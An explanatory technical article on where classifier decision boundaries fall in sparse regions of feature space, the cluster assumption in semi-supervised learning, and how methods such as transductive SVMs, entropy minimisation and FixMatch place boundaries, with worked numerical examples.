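# Decision boundaries in sparse regions of feature space and their dependence on a few training points

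## Classifiers, learned features and the space between classes

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, dog or ship. Its builders collect training data, which are examples labelled with the right classes, and run an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one per class. The surface where two regions meet is called a decision boundary.

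Decision boundaries often run through regions with few training examples, and those few may then determine exactly where the boundary lies. To judge whether that is a fault in the classifier or a harmless result of putting boundaries in sensible places, which is a harder question, we first need to define some terms.

### From an image to a predicted class

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image is a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, which a computer represents as 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. These raw numbers are a poor basis for comparing pictures. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), shows a portrait beside three copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are at the same pixel distance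 from the original, although the shifted copy looks identical to it.

A neural network therefore converts the image into a more useful list of numbers before classifying it. All the layers except the last do this, and together they are called the feature extractor. Their output is the feature vector z, and each possible z is a point in feature space. In ResNet-18, a common image network, z has 512 entries.

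The last layer, or output layer, is much simpler. For each class i it holds a list of weights wᵢ and one extra number bᵢ, and it computes a score:

sᵢ = wᵢ·z + bᵢ

The dot means that the layer multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. With z = (2, 1), w = (1, 3) and b = −1, the score is 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. In the Stanford lecture's example, the scores 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 give powers of 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest score.

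Training uses the same probabilities to compute a penalty for each example, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The penalty is 2.04 if the first of the three classes was correct and 0.14 if the second was. The algorithm adjusts the weights in every layer to reduce the average penalty, so it changes the feature space and the boundaries in it at the same time.

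### The boundary between two classes

Two classes tie where their scores are equal, that is, where w₁·z + b₁ = w₂·z + b₂. Moving everything to one side gives the equation of the boundary:

(w₁ − w₂)·z + b₁ − b₂ = 0

This describes a straight line if z has two entries, a plane if it has three, and a flat surface of 511 dimensions (a hyperplane) if it has 512. The vector w₁ − w₂ sets the surface's orientation, and changing b₁ − b₂ shifts the surface without rotating it. With ten classes, the surface is a decision boundary only where these two scores are the highest. Elsewhere another class has a higher score, so the tie doesn't affect the prediction.

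A boundary that is straight in feature space can be curved in input space. Suppose the boundary is the straight line z₁ = 1, and the feature extractor computes z₁ = x₁² + x₂² from an input with two numbers. The inputs on this boundary form a circle of radius 1. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the curvature in input space for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, at the boundary points closest to 1,000 images. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few.

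A hyperplane has no edges, and learned boundaries likewise extend past the data, so most of any boundary trivially lies in empty space. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes networks trained on two rings of points that all lie in one plane of a three-dimensional space. The learned boundaries extended above and below the plane, where there were no data. The interesting part of a boundary is between the classes, where real inputs might come near it.

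Training examples seldom fall in the space between classes. *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component* (2022) examines a fully trained network that classifies cats and dogs. The network gives almost every training image a probability close to one, and none of the images is ambiguous.

### Density and clusters

Density is the share of examples that lie near a point, per unit of volume. Silverman's *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (1986) lists the lengths of 107 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. The lengths form two clusters, around two and four minutes. Only four eruptions lasted between 2.4 and 3 minutes, so the gap between the clusters is a sparse region in one dimension.

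Silverman also derives a way to put a number on it. If the density at t is f, then about 2r·n·f of n observations should fall within a distance r of t. So choose a count k, measure the distance R from t to the k-th nearest observation, and solve for the density:

f ≈ k / (2nR)

With k = 10, the tenth-nearest eruption to a length of 1.85 minutes is 0.05 minutes away, which gives a density of 0.93 per minute. At 2.70 minutes, in the gap, the distance is 0.63 minutes and the density is 0.07 per minute. In d dimensions, the interval becomes a ball and the density is k / (nVRᵈ), where V is the volume of a ball of radius one.

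A point can lie in a sparse region without being near a decision boundary. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* with two interlocking crescents of points, one per class. A point well outside both crescents has few neighbours, yet it can be far from the boundary and get a confident prediction. They therefore compute two scores for each input. One compares the estimated density of the predicted class with that of the strongest competing class, and the other uses the density of the predicted class alone. To find misclassified inputs early, they ranked inputs by a combination of the two scores, which beat every other method they tried in 14 of 18 settings.

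### Why distance stands in for density

Estimating a density is easy in one dimension but practically impossible in 512. Carnegie Mellon's lecture notes *Density Estimation* give the best error rate that any method can guarantee. For densities with a typical degree of smoothness, the squared error shrinks in proportion to n to the power −4/(4 + d), where n is the number of observations and d is the number of dimensions. Halving that error takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension and 2¹²⁹ times as much, a 39-digit number, in 512. *Evading the curse of dimensionality in nonparametric density estimation* (2015) cites a case in which even ten dimensions require more than a million observations to match the accuracy of 50 in one dimension.

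The term Rᵈ in the formula also causes a problem. If one point's neighbours are 10 per cent farther away than another's, the estimated densities in 512 dimensions differ by a factor of about 10²¹. *Certified Interpolation Oversampling* (Yadav and Vijay, 2025) avoids this by using the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours directly, with a larger distance meaning a lower density. Ranking points by the distance to the k-th neighbour alone gives exactly the same order as the formula, and ranking them by the mean of the k distances gives nearly the same order. Either measure is enough for claims about sparse regions, because these only require knowing whether one place is sparser than another.

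Distance has weaknesses too. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out that in high dimensions the distances between points can become almost equal, so that "near" and "far" lose much of their meaning. The escape is that real data rarely fill the space they sit in. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that seemingly high-dimensional data often lie close to a curve or surface of far fewer dimensions. (That helps distances but hurts the textbook notion of density, which is infinite on such a surface.)

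Distances between learned features still carry information, though they are far from perfect for detecting unfamiliar images. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and used each image's distance to the 50th-nearest training image in feature space to detect images from unrelated collections. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of genuine CIFAR-10 images, the method wrongly accepted 29 per cent of the unrelated ones. A rival method that modelled each class as a bell-shaped cloud accepted 38 per cent, and a statistical test showed that the classes did not have that shape. Sun and colleagues rescaled every feature vector to length one, and report that raw distances from a standard classifier worked poorly.

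### Margin, error and overfitting

The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point. In feature space, the distance from a point z to the boundary between two classes is |(w₁ − w₂)·z + b₁ − b₂| divided by the length of w₁ − w₂. In input space, the distance is the size of the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted class. An image can be far from the boundary in one space and close to it in the other.

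If the geyser's eruptions of up to 2.50 minutes are labelled "short" and those of 2.72 minutes or more "long", the boundary with the widest margin is halfway between, at 2.61 minutes, with a margin of 0.11. Deleting the 2.72-minute eruption moves this boundary to 2.715 minutes, because the next-shortest long eruption lasted 2.93 minutes. Removing one observation out of 107 shifts the boundary by nearly half the width of the old gap, but every eruption keeps its class, including the deleted one. How far a boundary moves and how many predictions change are separate quantities that are often confused.

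Training error is the share of training examples that a classifier gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training example. Its training error is zero, because each training example is its own nearest neighbour, but it can still make test errors. For example, one dog photograph mislabelled "cat" creates a small region around it in which new dog photographs are also classified as cats. Voting among several neighbours removes most of these regions but introduces some training errors. In the Stanford lecture's example, voting among about seven neighbours gave the best accuracy on held-out data.

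Overfitting means fitting accidents of the training sample in a way that makes predictions on new data worse. A model with zero training error is therefore not overfitted if no alternative would have a lower test error, but zero training error does not guarantee good predictions. *Topologically Densified Distributions* (2020) considers a linear classifier that gets every training example right, with new examples falling close to the training ones. The classifier can still get new examples wrong if the boundary runs so close to the training points that part of their neighbourhood lies on the other side.

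### Three claims in one

Schneider (2023) claims in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors* that the decision boundary runs through sparse regions of feature space, that the few samples there heavily influence its exact location, and that the boundary is "likely overfitting". These three claims need to be tested separately.

1. **The boundary lies in a sparse region.** To test this, compare neighbour distances for points near the boundary with those for ordinary points.
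2. **A few training points fix its position there.** To test this, remove or alter training points, train again and see how far the boundary moves.
3. **This dependence is overfitting.** To test this, find out whether a boundary that depended less on those points would make fewer errors on new data.

A boundary can lie in a sparse region without depending on any few points. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) describes a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the closest centre. In the simplest version, the centre is the average of the class's training points. With 5,000 images per class, as in CIFAR-10, moving one image moves its class's centre only 1/5,000 as far. The boundary can therefore run through the emptiest part of the gap between classes and barely move when one of the images beside it is moved.

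A boundary can also depend on a few points in a dense region. Where two classes overlap, a nearest-neighbour boundary runs through dense data, but only two training points, one from each class, determine each short stretch of it.

The geyser boundary depended on one eruption, but removing it did no harm. A boundary's location in a sparse region does not by itself show whether the boundary is overfitted. Under the cluster assumption, which underlies much learning from unlabelled data, points joined by a path through dense regions probably share a class, so a sparse location is a reason for confidence. But the boundary through the sparsest region is not always the most accurate. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) gives an example with two features in which the boundary with the fewest expected errors differs from one that keeps more to sparse regions. The sparser boundary holds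 up better against small deliberate changes to the input but makes more mistakes on ordinary data.

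## The cluster assumption in semi-supervised learning

Labels are often harder to obtain than inputs. Tan and Zang (2026), in *High-dimensional Semi-supervised Classification via the Fermat Distance*, give the example of cancer screening, where a CT scan is quick but an expert's evaluation takes time. Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The unlabelled examples show where inputs are dense or sparse, which is useful only if density is related to the labels.

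### What inputs alone can reveal

A census of a million people's ages doesn't show the age of legal adulthood, because legislators chose that threshold and the distribution of ages would look much the same whether they had chosen 18 or 21. The ages of a few people labelled "adult" or "minor" would narrow the threshold down more than the whole census.

Mey and Loog (2022), in *Improved Generalization in Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe the general version of this problem. Suppose that one set of parameters, μ, governs where the inputs fall, that another set, θ, governs how labels depend on inputs, and that the two are independent. The joint probability of the parameters and the data is then

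p(μ) · p(θ) · ∏ p(xᵢ | μ) · ∏ p(yⱼ | xⱼ, θ)

The first product runs over all inputs and the second over the labelled examples only. Since θ doesn't appear in the first product, unlabelled inputs don't change any conclusion about θ.

With handwritten digits, by contrast, the writer decides on a 0 or a 1 before producing the image. The distribution of images is therefore a mixture of one distribution per digit, and its shape carries information about the classes. This agrees with a causal analysis in Mey and Loog's survey, in which unlabelled inputs can improve the prediction of a label from an input if the label causes the input, but not if the input causes the label.

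As a small exception, density can help even when it has no bearing on the labels, because it shows which inputs are common and therefore which errors matter most. A learner can reweight its labelled examples accordingly. In the analysis Mey and Loog describe, though, reweighting helps only when no setting of the model's parameters matches the true label probabilities.

### From an intuition to a definition

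Chapelle and Zien (2005), in *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation*, called the cluster assumption key to successful semi-supervised learning. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, stated it in two ways. The first is that points in the same cluster are likely to share a class, though a class may contain several clusters. The second, low-density separation, is that "the decision boundary should lie in a low-density region". In their example, an image exactly on the boundary between the digits 0 and 1 would probably look like a very elongated zero, which people rarely write.

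Neither statement is precise enough to use in a proof, and neither is Seeger's earlier wording, which refers to paths through regions of relatively high density. In *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption*, Rigollet (2007) pointed out two gaps in Seeger's wording. "Relatively high" has no definite meaning, and labels can be partly random, so even identical inputs may have different labels.

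His version fills both gaps. Let p(x) be the density of inputs and choose a level c. The set

L(c) = {x : p(x) ≥ c}

contains all the places where the density is at least c, and its connected parts are the clusters. Next, let η(x) be the probability that an input x has label 1 rather than 0. The best possible classifier predicts 1 wherever η(x) is at least 1/2. The cluster assumption is that this best prediction is the same throughout each cluster.

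Labels inside a cluster may therefore be noisy, as long as the more likely label is the same throughout. For two inputs x and x′, the probability that their labels agree minus the probability that they differ is (2η(x) − 1)(2η(x′) − 1). This is negative only if η is above 1/2 at one input and below 1/2 at the other, which the assumption rules out within a cluster.

Two large regions joined by an infinitely thin thread are technically connected, so Rigollet excluded such threads. He also merged regions closer together than a chosen distance, because a very narrow gap can't be detected from a finite sample.

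### When the two statements are equivalent

Chapelle and colleagues treat the two statements as equivalent, and at a fixed level c they are, provided that "the decision boundary" means the best one, where η = 1/2. Suppose that this boundary stays where the density is below c. A path inside a cluster never enters that region, so it never crosses the boundary, and the best prediction is the same at both ends. Conversely, if the best prediction is constant on every cluster, the boundary can't cut through any of them and has to stay where the density is below c. (This assumes that η varies continuously and doesn't merely touch 1/2.)

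The equivalence holds only for the best boundary. A threshold of ten metres on human height lies in a very sparse region, but it puts everyone on the same side. Low-density separation is therefore at most a necessary condition, and labels have to rule out the useless boundaries that meet it.

It also fails where Rigollet merges neighbouring regions. If the sparse gap between two classes is very narrow, the best boundary can run through the gap even though the merged cluster contains both classes.

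Under the cluster assumption, the best boundary lies somewhere the density is below level c, but not necessarily where it is lowest, though many algorithms look for a boundary there.

### Two Gaussian classes

For example, if two equally likely classes have Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 1 and means at −a and a, the best threshold is always 0 by symmetry. Whether that threshold lies in a sparse region depends on a.

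| | Means at −3 and 3 | Means at −0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Density at the best threshold | 0.004 | 0.352 |
| Density at each class mean | 0.199 | 0.320 |
| Lowest possible error | 0.13% | 30.9% |
| Inputs that change class if the threshold moves to 0.5 | 0.3% | 17.1% |
| Error with the threshold at 0.5 | 0.32% | 32.9% |

With means at −3 and 3, the density at the boundary is about 45 times lower than at the class means. At level c = 0.05, the clusters are the intervals from −4.66 to −1.34 and from 1.34 to 4.66. Together they contain about 90 per cent of all inputs, and the best prediction is constant on each. If c drops to 0.004, the two intervals join at zero. The assumption then requires a single label across the merged interval and is false. Whether the assumption holds can therefore depend on the level, and as Rigollet notes, it becomes more restrictive as the level falls.

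With means at −0.5 and 0.5, the best threshold is at the peak of the density. Every level set below the peak is a single interval around zero, so the cluster assumption fails at all of those levels. A learner that avoided dense regions would move the threshold away from zero. At a threshold of 2, for example, the density is only 0.07, but the error is 47 per cent, barely better than random guessing.

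For two equal Gaussians with unit variance and means at −a and a, the curvature of the density at zero is proportional to a² − 1, so there is a valley between the classes only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. At exactly two standard deviations, the lowest possible error rate is 16 per cent. The best boundary therefore lies at a density peak whenever the classes overlap enough to make the lowest possible error rate 16 per cent or more.

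The last two rows of the table distinguish how far the boundary moves from how the move affects predictions. The same shift of half a standard deviation reclassifies 3 in 1,000 inputs in the sparse case and 171 in 1,000 in the dense case. In the dense case, the error rises by only two percentage points because the newly correct predictions nearly balance the newly wrong ones.

Classes with unequal spreads cause a subtler problem. In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál combined a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 with another with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. The density has two peaks with a clear valley between them, but the valley's lowest point is at 2.36 and the best threshold is at 1.66. They give the errors at these two points as about 0.21 and 0.17, each the sum of the two classes' error rates. Averaged over equally likely classes, the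 errors are 10.7 and 8.5 per cent. The formal assumption can also fail when there are two visible clusters, each produced by one class. Here, at c = 0.09, for instance, the left cluster extends to about 1.9, past the best threshold.

In the most extreme example, one class's density falls linearly while the other's rises slightly less steeply. The total density therefore decreases until the first class's density reaches zero, and a threshold at that lowest point makes twice as many errors as the best threshold. These examples are about as favourable to the cluster assumption as possible, since each class has a single density peak and a single label.

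### How few labels a good clustering needs

Where the cluster assumption does hold, the potential gain is large, because labels only have to name the clusters. In Rigollet's method, the labelled points in each cluster vote, and the whole cluster gets the majority label. If the clusters are known, the excess error inside them (the error beyond the lowest possible) is at most

2e^(−nδ²/2)

Here n is the number of labelled points. Each cluster has a value equal to its share of the inputs times the average of |2η(x) − 1| within it, and δ is the smallest of these values. Small clusters and noisy labels both make δ smaller. For the means at −3 and 3 and c = 0.05, δ is about 0.45. The bound on the excess error is then a little over one percentage point with 50 labels and below 0.01 percentage points with 100. Typical supervised bounds fall in proportion to 1/√n, or to 1/n in good cases, so doubling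 the labels at best halves the bound.

Castelli and Cover, whose result Mey and Loog summarise, had reached an exponential rate by another route in 1995. They assumed unlimited unlabelled data and a mixture that can be split into its class distributions in only one way, as a mixture of Gaussians can. The learner then knows both class distributions, f₁ and f₂, and needs labels only to find out which is which. If the classes are equally likely, the excess error after n labels shrinks roughly as the n-th power of ∫√(f₁(x)f₂(x))dx, a measure of overlap. For two Gaussians of standard deviation 1 whose means are D apart, this integral is e^(−D²/8). Each additional label therefore divides the excess error by about 90 when the means are at −3 and 3, and by only about 1.13 when they are at −0.5 and 0.5. The decline is exponential in both cases.

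Unlabelled data can help even where the best boundary runs through the densest region, if the learner knows the shape of the class distributions. This is a strong assumption. For example, the class distributions that Sun and colleagues tested in a trained network's feature space were not Gaussian.

Rigollet's approach works for clusters of almost any shape, but it must estimate them from the unlabelled inputs. The resulting error shrinks only as a power of m, the number of unlabelled inputs. The error from the labelled data falls exponentially in n, the number of labels, so m must grow exponentially in n for the clustering error to fall as fast. Tan and Zang avoid estimating clusters by using a distance that is short along dense paths and long across sparse gaps. The error from estimating this distance falls exponentially in the total number of inputs. They also proved that no method can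 beat an exponential rate in the number of labels, and that a nearest-neighbour classifier given the true distances nearly achieves this rate.

The bounds of Rigollet and of Tan and Zang apply only inside the clusters. Rigollet proved that unlabelled data can't improve the rate outside them, because the assumption doesn't restrict the labels there. The boundary lies outside the clusters, so the cluster assumption can determine which label each cluster gets without determining where in the gap the boundary lies. With means at −3 and 3, every threshold between −1.34 and 1.34 labels both clusters correctly, but the total error ranges from 0.13 per cent in the middle to 2.4 per cent at either end.

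### When the unlabelled data are redundant

Even a correct cluster assumption doesn't help if the labelled examples already reveal the clusters. Singh, Nowak and Zhu, in *Unlabeled data* (2008), worked out when this happens. In their model, each cluster has a sharp edge, and the target is a number rather than a class and varies smoothly within each region the edges mark out. In a d-dimensional unit cube, n labelled points are typically about n^(−1/d) apart, and m unlabelled points about m^(−1/d). Whether the unlabelled points help depends on how these spacings compare with the gap between the clusters, or with their overlap.

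| Clusters | Do unlabelled data help? |
|---|---|
| Gap wider than the labelled spacing | No, the labelled points already show it |
| Gap between the labelled and the unlabelled spacing | Yes |
| Gap or overlap narrower than the unlabelled spacing | No, neither sample shows it |
| Overlap wider than the unlabelled spacing | Yes |

In the last row, the clusters overlap, so there is no sparse gap between them. Density is still informative about the predictions in this model, because it jumps at the edges of the overlap and a large enough unlabelled sample reveals the jumps.

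In ten dimensions, and for a target with two well-behaved derivatives, halving the worst-case error takes about 11 times as many labels if the learner can tell the clusters apart and about 1,000 times as many if it can't. But finding the clusters can take a very large number of unlabelled points. In two dimensions, 100 labelled points are about 0.1 apart and 10,000 unlabelled ones about 0.01, so the unlabelled points can reveal much smaller gaps between clusters. In ten dimensions the spacings are 0.63 and 0.40, so the unlabelled points add much less detail. The guarantees in the table also assume that m, the number of unlabelled inputs, is far larger than n²ᵈ, which is 10⁴⁰ for 100 labels in ten dimensions. These results explain how unlabelled data could help, but they can't guarantee that a real collection of images is large enough, unless the images lie close to a surface of very few dimensions.

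### The case for scepticism

Ben-David and colleagues asked what unlabelled data can guarantee without any assumption about the labels. They assumed the learner knows the distribution of inputs perfectly. For smooth distributions and simple rules on a line, such as thresholds, even this knowledge can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than a constant factor, such as 2. They conjectured that something similar holds for every class of rules and every distribution of inputs.

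The conjecture is false in full generality. Mey and Loog describe classes of rules so rich that no number of labelled examples is sure to be enough for a supervised learner, while a learner that knows the distribution of inputs can discard most of the rules and learn with the rest. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) take the opposing view to the conjecture in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*. Slightly weaker versions of the conjecture hold for less rich classes. In *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019) still described the exact conditions under which unlabelled data helps as not fully understood.

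In a second argument, Ben-David and colleagues accept Rigollet's cluster assumption but still find only a limited benefit from knowing the clusters. A supervised learner could divide the space into k cells, one per cluster, each containing the points closest to some centre. They calculate that it needs at most about d times as many labels as a learner that knows the clusters, where d is the number of dimensions. The saving is negligible on a line but could be large in 512 dimensions. The argument also requires clusters that such cells can separate, which rules out two interlocking crescents because the border between two cells is straight.

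This is consistent with the exponential rates because Rigollet's bound keeps the distribution fixed as the number of labels grows, while a worst-case guarantee has to cover every distribution for each n, including ones with ever noisier labels. Mey and Loog give the example of δ = 1/√n. The factor e^(−nδ²/2) then stays at about 0.61 however large n is, and the excess error falls only at the ordinary rate of 1/√n. Fast learning therefore requires one class to be clearly more common than the other within each cluster. Tan and Zang explicitly require this by keeping η at least a fixed distance from 1/2.

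### Testing the assumption

In *Semi-supervised Classification for Noisy Functional Data with Application to Astronomical Spectra*, Tan, Jian and Zang (2026) tested density-based classifiers both where the cluster assumption holds and where it fails. Each input was a whole curve, measured with noise at 100 points. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 curves, 20 to 200 of them labeled, and they averaged the results over 100 datasets per setting.

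In three of their four models, the classes formed three spirals with sparse gaps between them, and the density-based classifiers beat the supervised ones in nearly all of these settings. In the fourth model, both classes were Gaussian, with a sine wave added to one, and the best boundary didn't lie in a sparse region. Two supervised methods did better than the density-based ones on this model. This is the same failure as with the overlapping Gaussians, except that the inputs here were curves.

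The same researchers also classified 2,981 stellar spectra from the Gaia space telescope. Their density-based classifiers beat every supervised method, and the best of them was about 5 to 7 per cent more accurate than the weakest supervised one. However, the test probably favoured the cluster assumption, because the labels came from another program and the comparison used only the 575 spectra with a confidence score above 0.6, which leaves out many of the stars that are hard to tell apart. Among the remaining spectra, the other program had placed 493 stars in a group of pulsating stars, but the best classifier labelled them eclipsing binaries. These two classes are known to have similar spectra. The experiments by Tan and Zang have a similar limitation, since Tan and Zang chose image and gene datasets that were likely to satisfy the assumption.

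It is hard to know in advance whether the cluster assumption holds for a new problem. Unlabelled inputs can reveal a sparse gap but not whether the classes change there, and Mey and Loog consider it unclear whether anyone can effectively verify such assumptions. One safeguard is to train one model with the density information and one without, then use held-out labelled examples to choose between them. In a regression setting that they describe, this adds an error of order ln(n)/n. The added error is modest compared with ordinary learning rates, but it falls far more slowly than an exponential bound, so a learner that has to check the cluster assumption is no longer guaranteed the fastest rates.

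## How training places the boundary between clusters

Most methods that rely on the cluster assumption move the boundary into a gap between clusters by adding a penalty on unlabelled points to the training objective. The penalties differ mainly in how they act on points close to the boundary. Ordinary supervised training has no such penalty, but it also tends to leave empty space around the boundary.

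### A margin around unlabelled points

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin. Let the two classes have labels y = 1 and y = −1, and let f(x) = w·x + b. The sign of f(x) gives the predicted class, and |f(x)|/‖w‖ is the distance to the boundary, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The SVM minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ))

The sum runs over the labelled points, and the constant C sets its weight. A labelled point adds nothing to the sum if it is on the correct side of the boundary and at least 1/‖w‖ away from it. The first term keeps ‖w‖ small, which keeps this distance large.

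The transductive SVM, which Joachims describes in a chapter of the book by Chapelle and colleagues, also chooses a label for every unlabelled point and applies the same kind of penalty to it. The cheapest label is always the one that the classifier already predicts, which turns yf(x) into |f(x)|. The extra term is therefore

C* Σ max(0, 1 − |f(xⱼ)|)

An unlabelled point on the boundary adds 1 to the penalty, a point with |f(x)| = 0.6 adds 0.4, and a point with |f(x)| of 1 or more adds nothing. The penalty is therefore a weighted count of the unlabelled points in a strip around the boundary, with the closest points weighted most. It roughly estimates the density at the boundary and is smallest when the strip lies in a sparse region.

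The term is also zero if all the unlabelled points lie far away on one side, as with the ten-metre threshold on human height. This happens in text classification, where Joachims notes that putting every unlabelled document in the same class typically gives a wider margin than any other labelling. His program therefore fixes the share of documents in each class at the start, then swaps labels only in pairs, one from each class.

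Another difficulty is that the penalty peaks at the boundary. Points just to either side of the peak push the boundary in opposite directions, so the result depends on where the boundary starts. Exact methods can find the best labelling for fewer than about 100 unlabelled points. Joachims's program handles 100,000, but it may stop at a labelling that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

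On a collection of Reuters news articles, the transductive SVM's advantage over an ordinary SVM was largest when there were few labelled documents and many unlabelled ones. Results on other problems were mixed. The transductive SVM was substantially better at recognising certain control sequences in genes, for example, but worse at predicting what proteins do.

### Entropy minimisation

Neural networks output probabilities, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how undecided the network is:

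H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With two classes, the entropy of a prediction is 0.69 nats on the boundary, 0.33 when the leading class has a probability of 0.9, and 0.06 when it has a probability of 0.99. Minimising the average entropy of predictions on unlabelled points therefore favours boundaries with few points nearby.

For a single point, let u be the difference between the two classes' scores and p the probability of the leading class. The slope of the entropy pushes u away from zero with strength |u|·p(1 − p). This strength is zero exactly on the boundary, reaches its maximum of 0.22 when p is about 0.82, and falls to 0.05 at p = 0.99. The slightest advantage for one class therefore decides which way a point on the boundary moves.

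The push can also lower the entropy without improving the boundary. Doubling all the weights and offsets in the output layer doubles u, which raises a probability of 0.9 to 0.988 without moving the boundary. A network can therefore give nearly every unlabelled point a probability close to 0 or 1 even if its boundary runs through a dense region. In an SVM, the ½‖w‖² term limits this growth in the weights. Neural networks often use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step.

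Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, identified two other problems. Confident points have the most reliable predictions but almost no effect on training, because their push is so weak. Entropy minimisation also tends to put too many points in the classes that are easiest to predict, much as an unconstrained transductive SVM puts everything in one class. They split the entropy into two parts:

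H = −Σ pᵢsᵢ + ln Σ exp(sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the score of class i. Minimising the first part favours the leading class, while minimising the second restrains it. The proposed method, AdaDEM, rescales the first part so that confident points count for more. It replaces the second with a correction based on a running average of past predictions, which holds back classes that the network predicts too often. These changes raised the accuracy of entropy minimisation from 72.6 to 75.8 per cent on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and from 76.5 to 83.7 per cent on the satellite images of EuroSat.

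### Consistency under small changes

Consistency training takes an unlabelled image, makes two randomly altered copies x′ and x″, and penalises the squared difference between the network's predictions for them:

‖p(x′) − p(x″)‖²

If an alteration changes the score difference u by a small amount ε, the probability changes by about p(1 − p)ε. The penalty is proportional to the square of p(1 − p), which is about 640 times as large on the boundary as at p = 0.99. Training can reduce the penalty by moving the boundary so that it no longer passes between the two copies, or by making the prediction flatter. A network that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 everywhere has no penalty, so consistency alone doesn't push a point away from the boundary as entropy minimisation does.

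Consistency regularization trains a model to make the same prediction for an input and its altered copies. Its advantage is that the alterations, rather than pixel distances, determine which inputs count as neighbours. For example, a portrait shifted by one pixel counts as a neighbour of the original. A variant called virtual adversarial training searches for the small change that alters the prediction most, usually one towards the boundary.

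### Pseudo-labels and FixMatch

A pseudo-label is a network's own prediction for an unlabelled point, used as if it were a true label. Training on it with cross-entropy pushes the point further towards the side of the boundary it is already on, with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the pseudo-label. The push is strongest at the boundary, where the prediction is least reliable, so many methods ignore points below a confidence threshold.

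| Probability of the leading class | Push from entropy | Push from a pseudo-label | Push with a threshold of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50, to either side | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With a threshold, a point near the boundary feels no direct push, and the remaining points feel only a weak one. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, solved this problem by combining pseudo-labels with consistency training. FixMatch processes each unlabelled image in three steps:

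1. It flips or shifts the image slightly and computes the network's prediction.
2. If one class has a probability of at least 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise, the image doesn't count in this training step.
3. It distorts the original image heavily and trains the network to predict the pseudo-label for the distorted copy.

The distorted copy may fall close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. If the network gives the pseudo-label a probability of only 0.3 there, the push is 0.7. Images in the middle of a cluster, which the network classifies confidently, can thus push the boundary away from less typical images that resemble their distorted copies. The less typical images may then pass the threshold too and push the boundary further. The process should slow at a gap that the distortions don't bridge, which is how FixMatch can place the boundary in a sparse region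 without estimating density.

With 250 labelled images from CIFAR-10, consistency training alone had an error of 54 per cent and pseudo-labels alone 50 per cent, but FixMatch, which combines the two, had an error of 5 per cent. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy distortions with slight ones, accuracy peaked at 45 per cent and then fell to 12 per cent. A threshold of 0.95 gave the lowest error. A low threshold let the network use more images but raised the error by more than 1.5 percentage points.

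More recent methods, such as FreeMatch, adjust the threshold during training. Ma and colleagues compared several methods, averaging accuracy over different numbers of labels. On CIFAR-100, FreeMatch reached 82.6 per cent, FixMatch 79.3 per cent and plain entropy minimisation 72.6 per cent. Adding AdaDEM to FixMatch raised accuracy by five points on EuroSat but by only 0.2 on CIFAR-100, and lowered it slightly on two of the six datasets.

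### How one wrong pseudo-label can capture a cluster

Suppose that class A forms a cluster from −1 to 1 on a line and class B forms another from 3 to 5, with points spaced 0.1 apart in each. The learner has one labelled example of A, at 0, and one of B, an outlier at 7.1. It repeatedly finds the unlabelled point closest to any labelled point and gives it the label of its nearest labelled point.

The first 20 pseudo-labels are correct and fill the cluster of A. The next candidates are the point at 3, which is 2.0 from the nearest A, and the point at 5, which is 2.1 from the example of B. The learner picks the point at 3 and labels it A. Each remaining point in that cluster is then, in turn, 0.1 from a point labelled A, so all 21 points get the wrong label. The boundary ends up at 6.05, halfway between the point at 5 and the example of B at 7.1.

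If the example of B had been at 6.9, the point at 5 would have been the closest and got the correct label. The rest of its cluster would then have got the same label, and the boundary would have been at 2. Moving one labelled point by 0.2 moves the boundary by about 4 and changes half the predictions.

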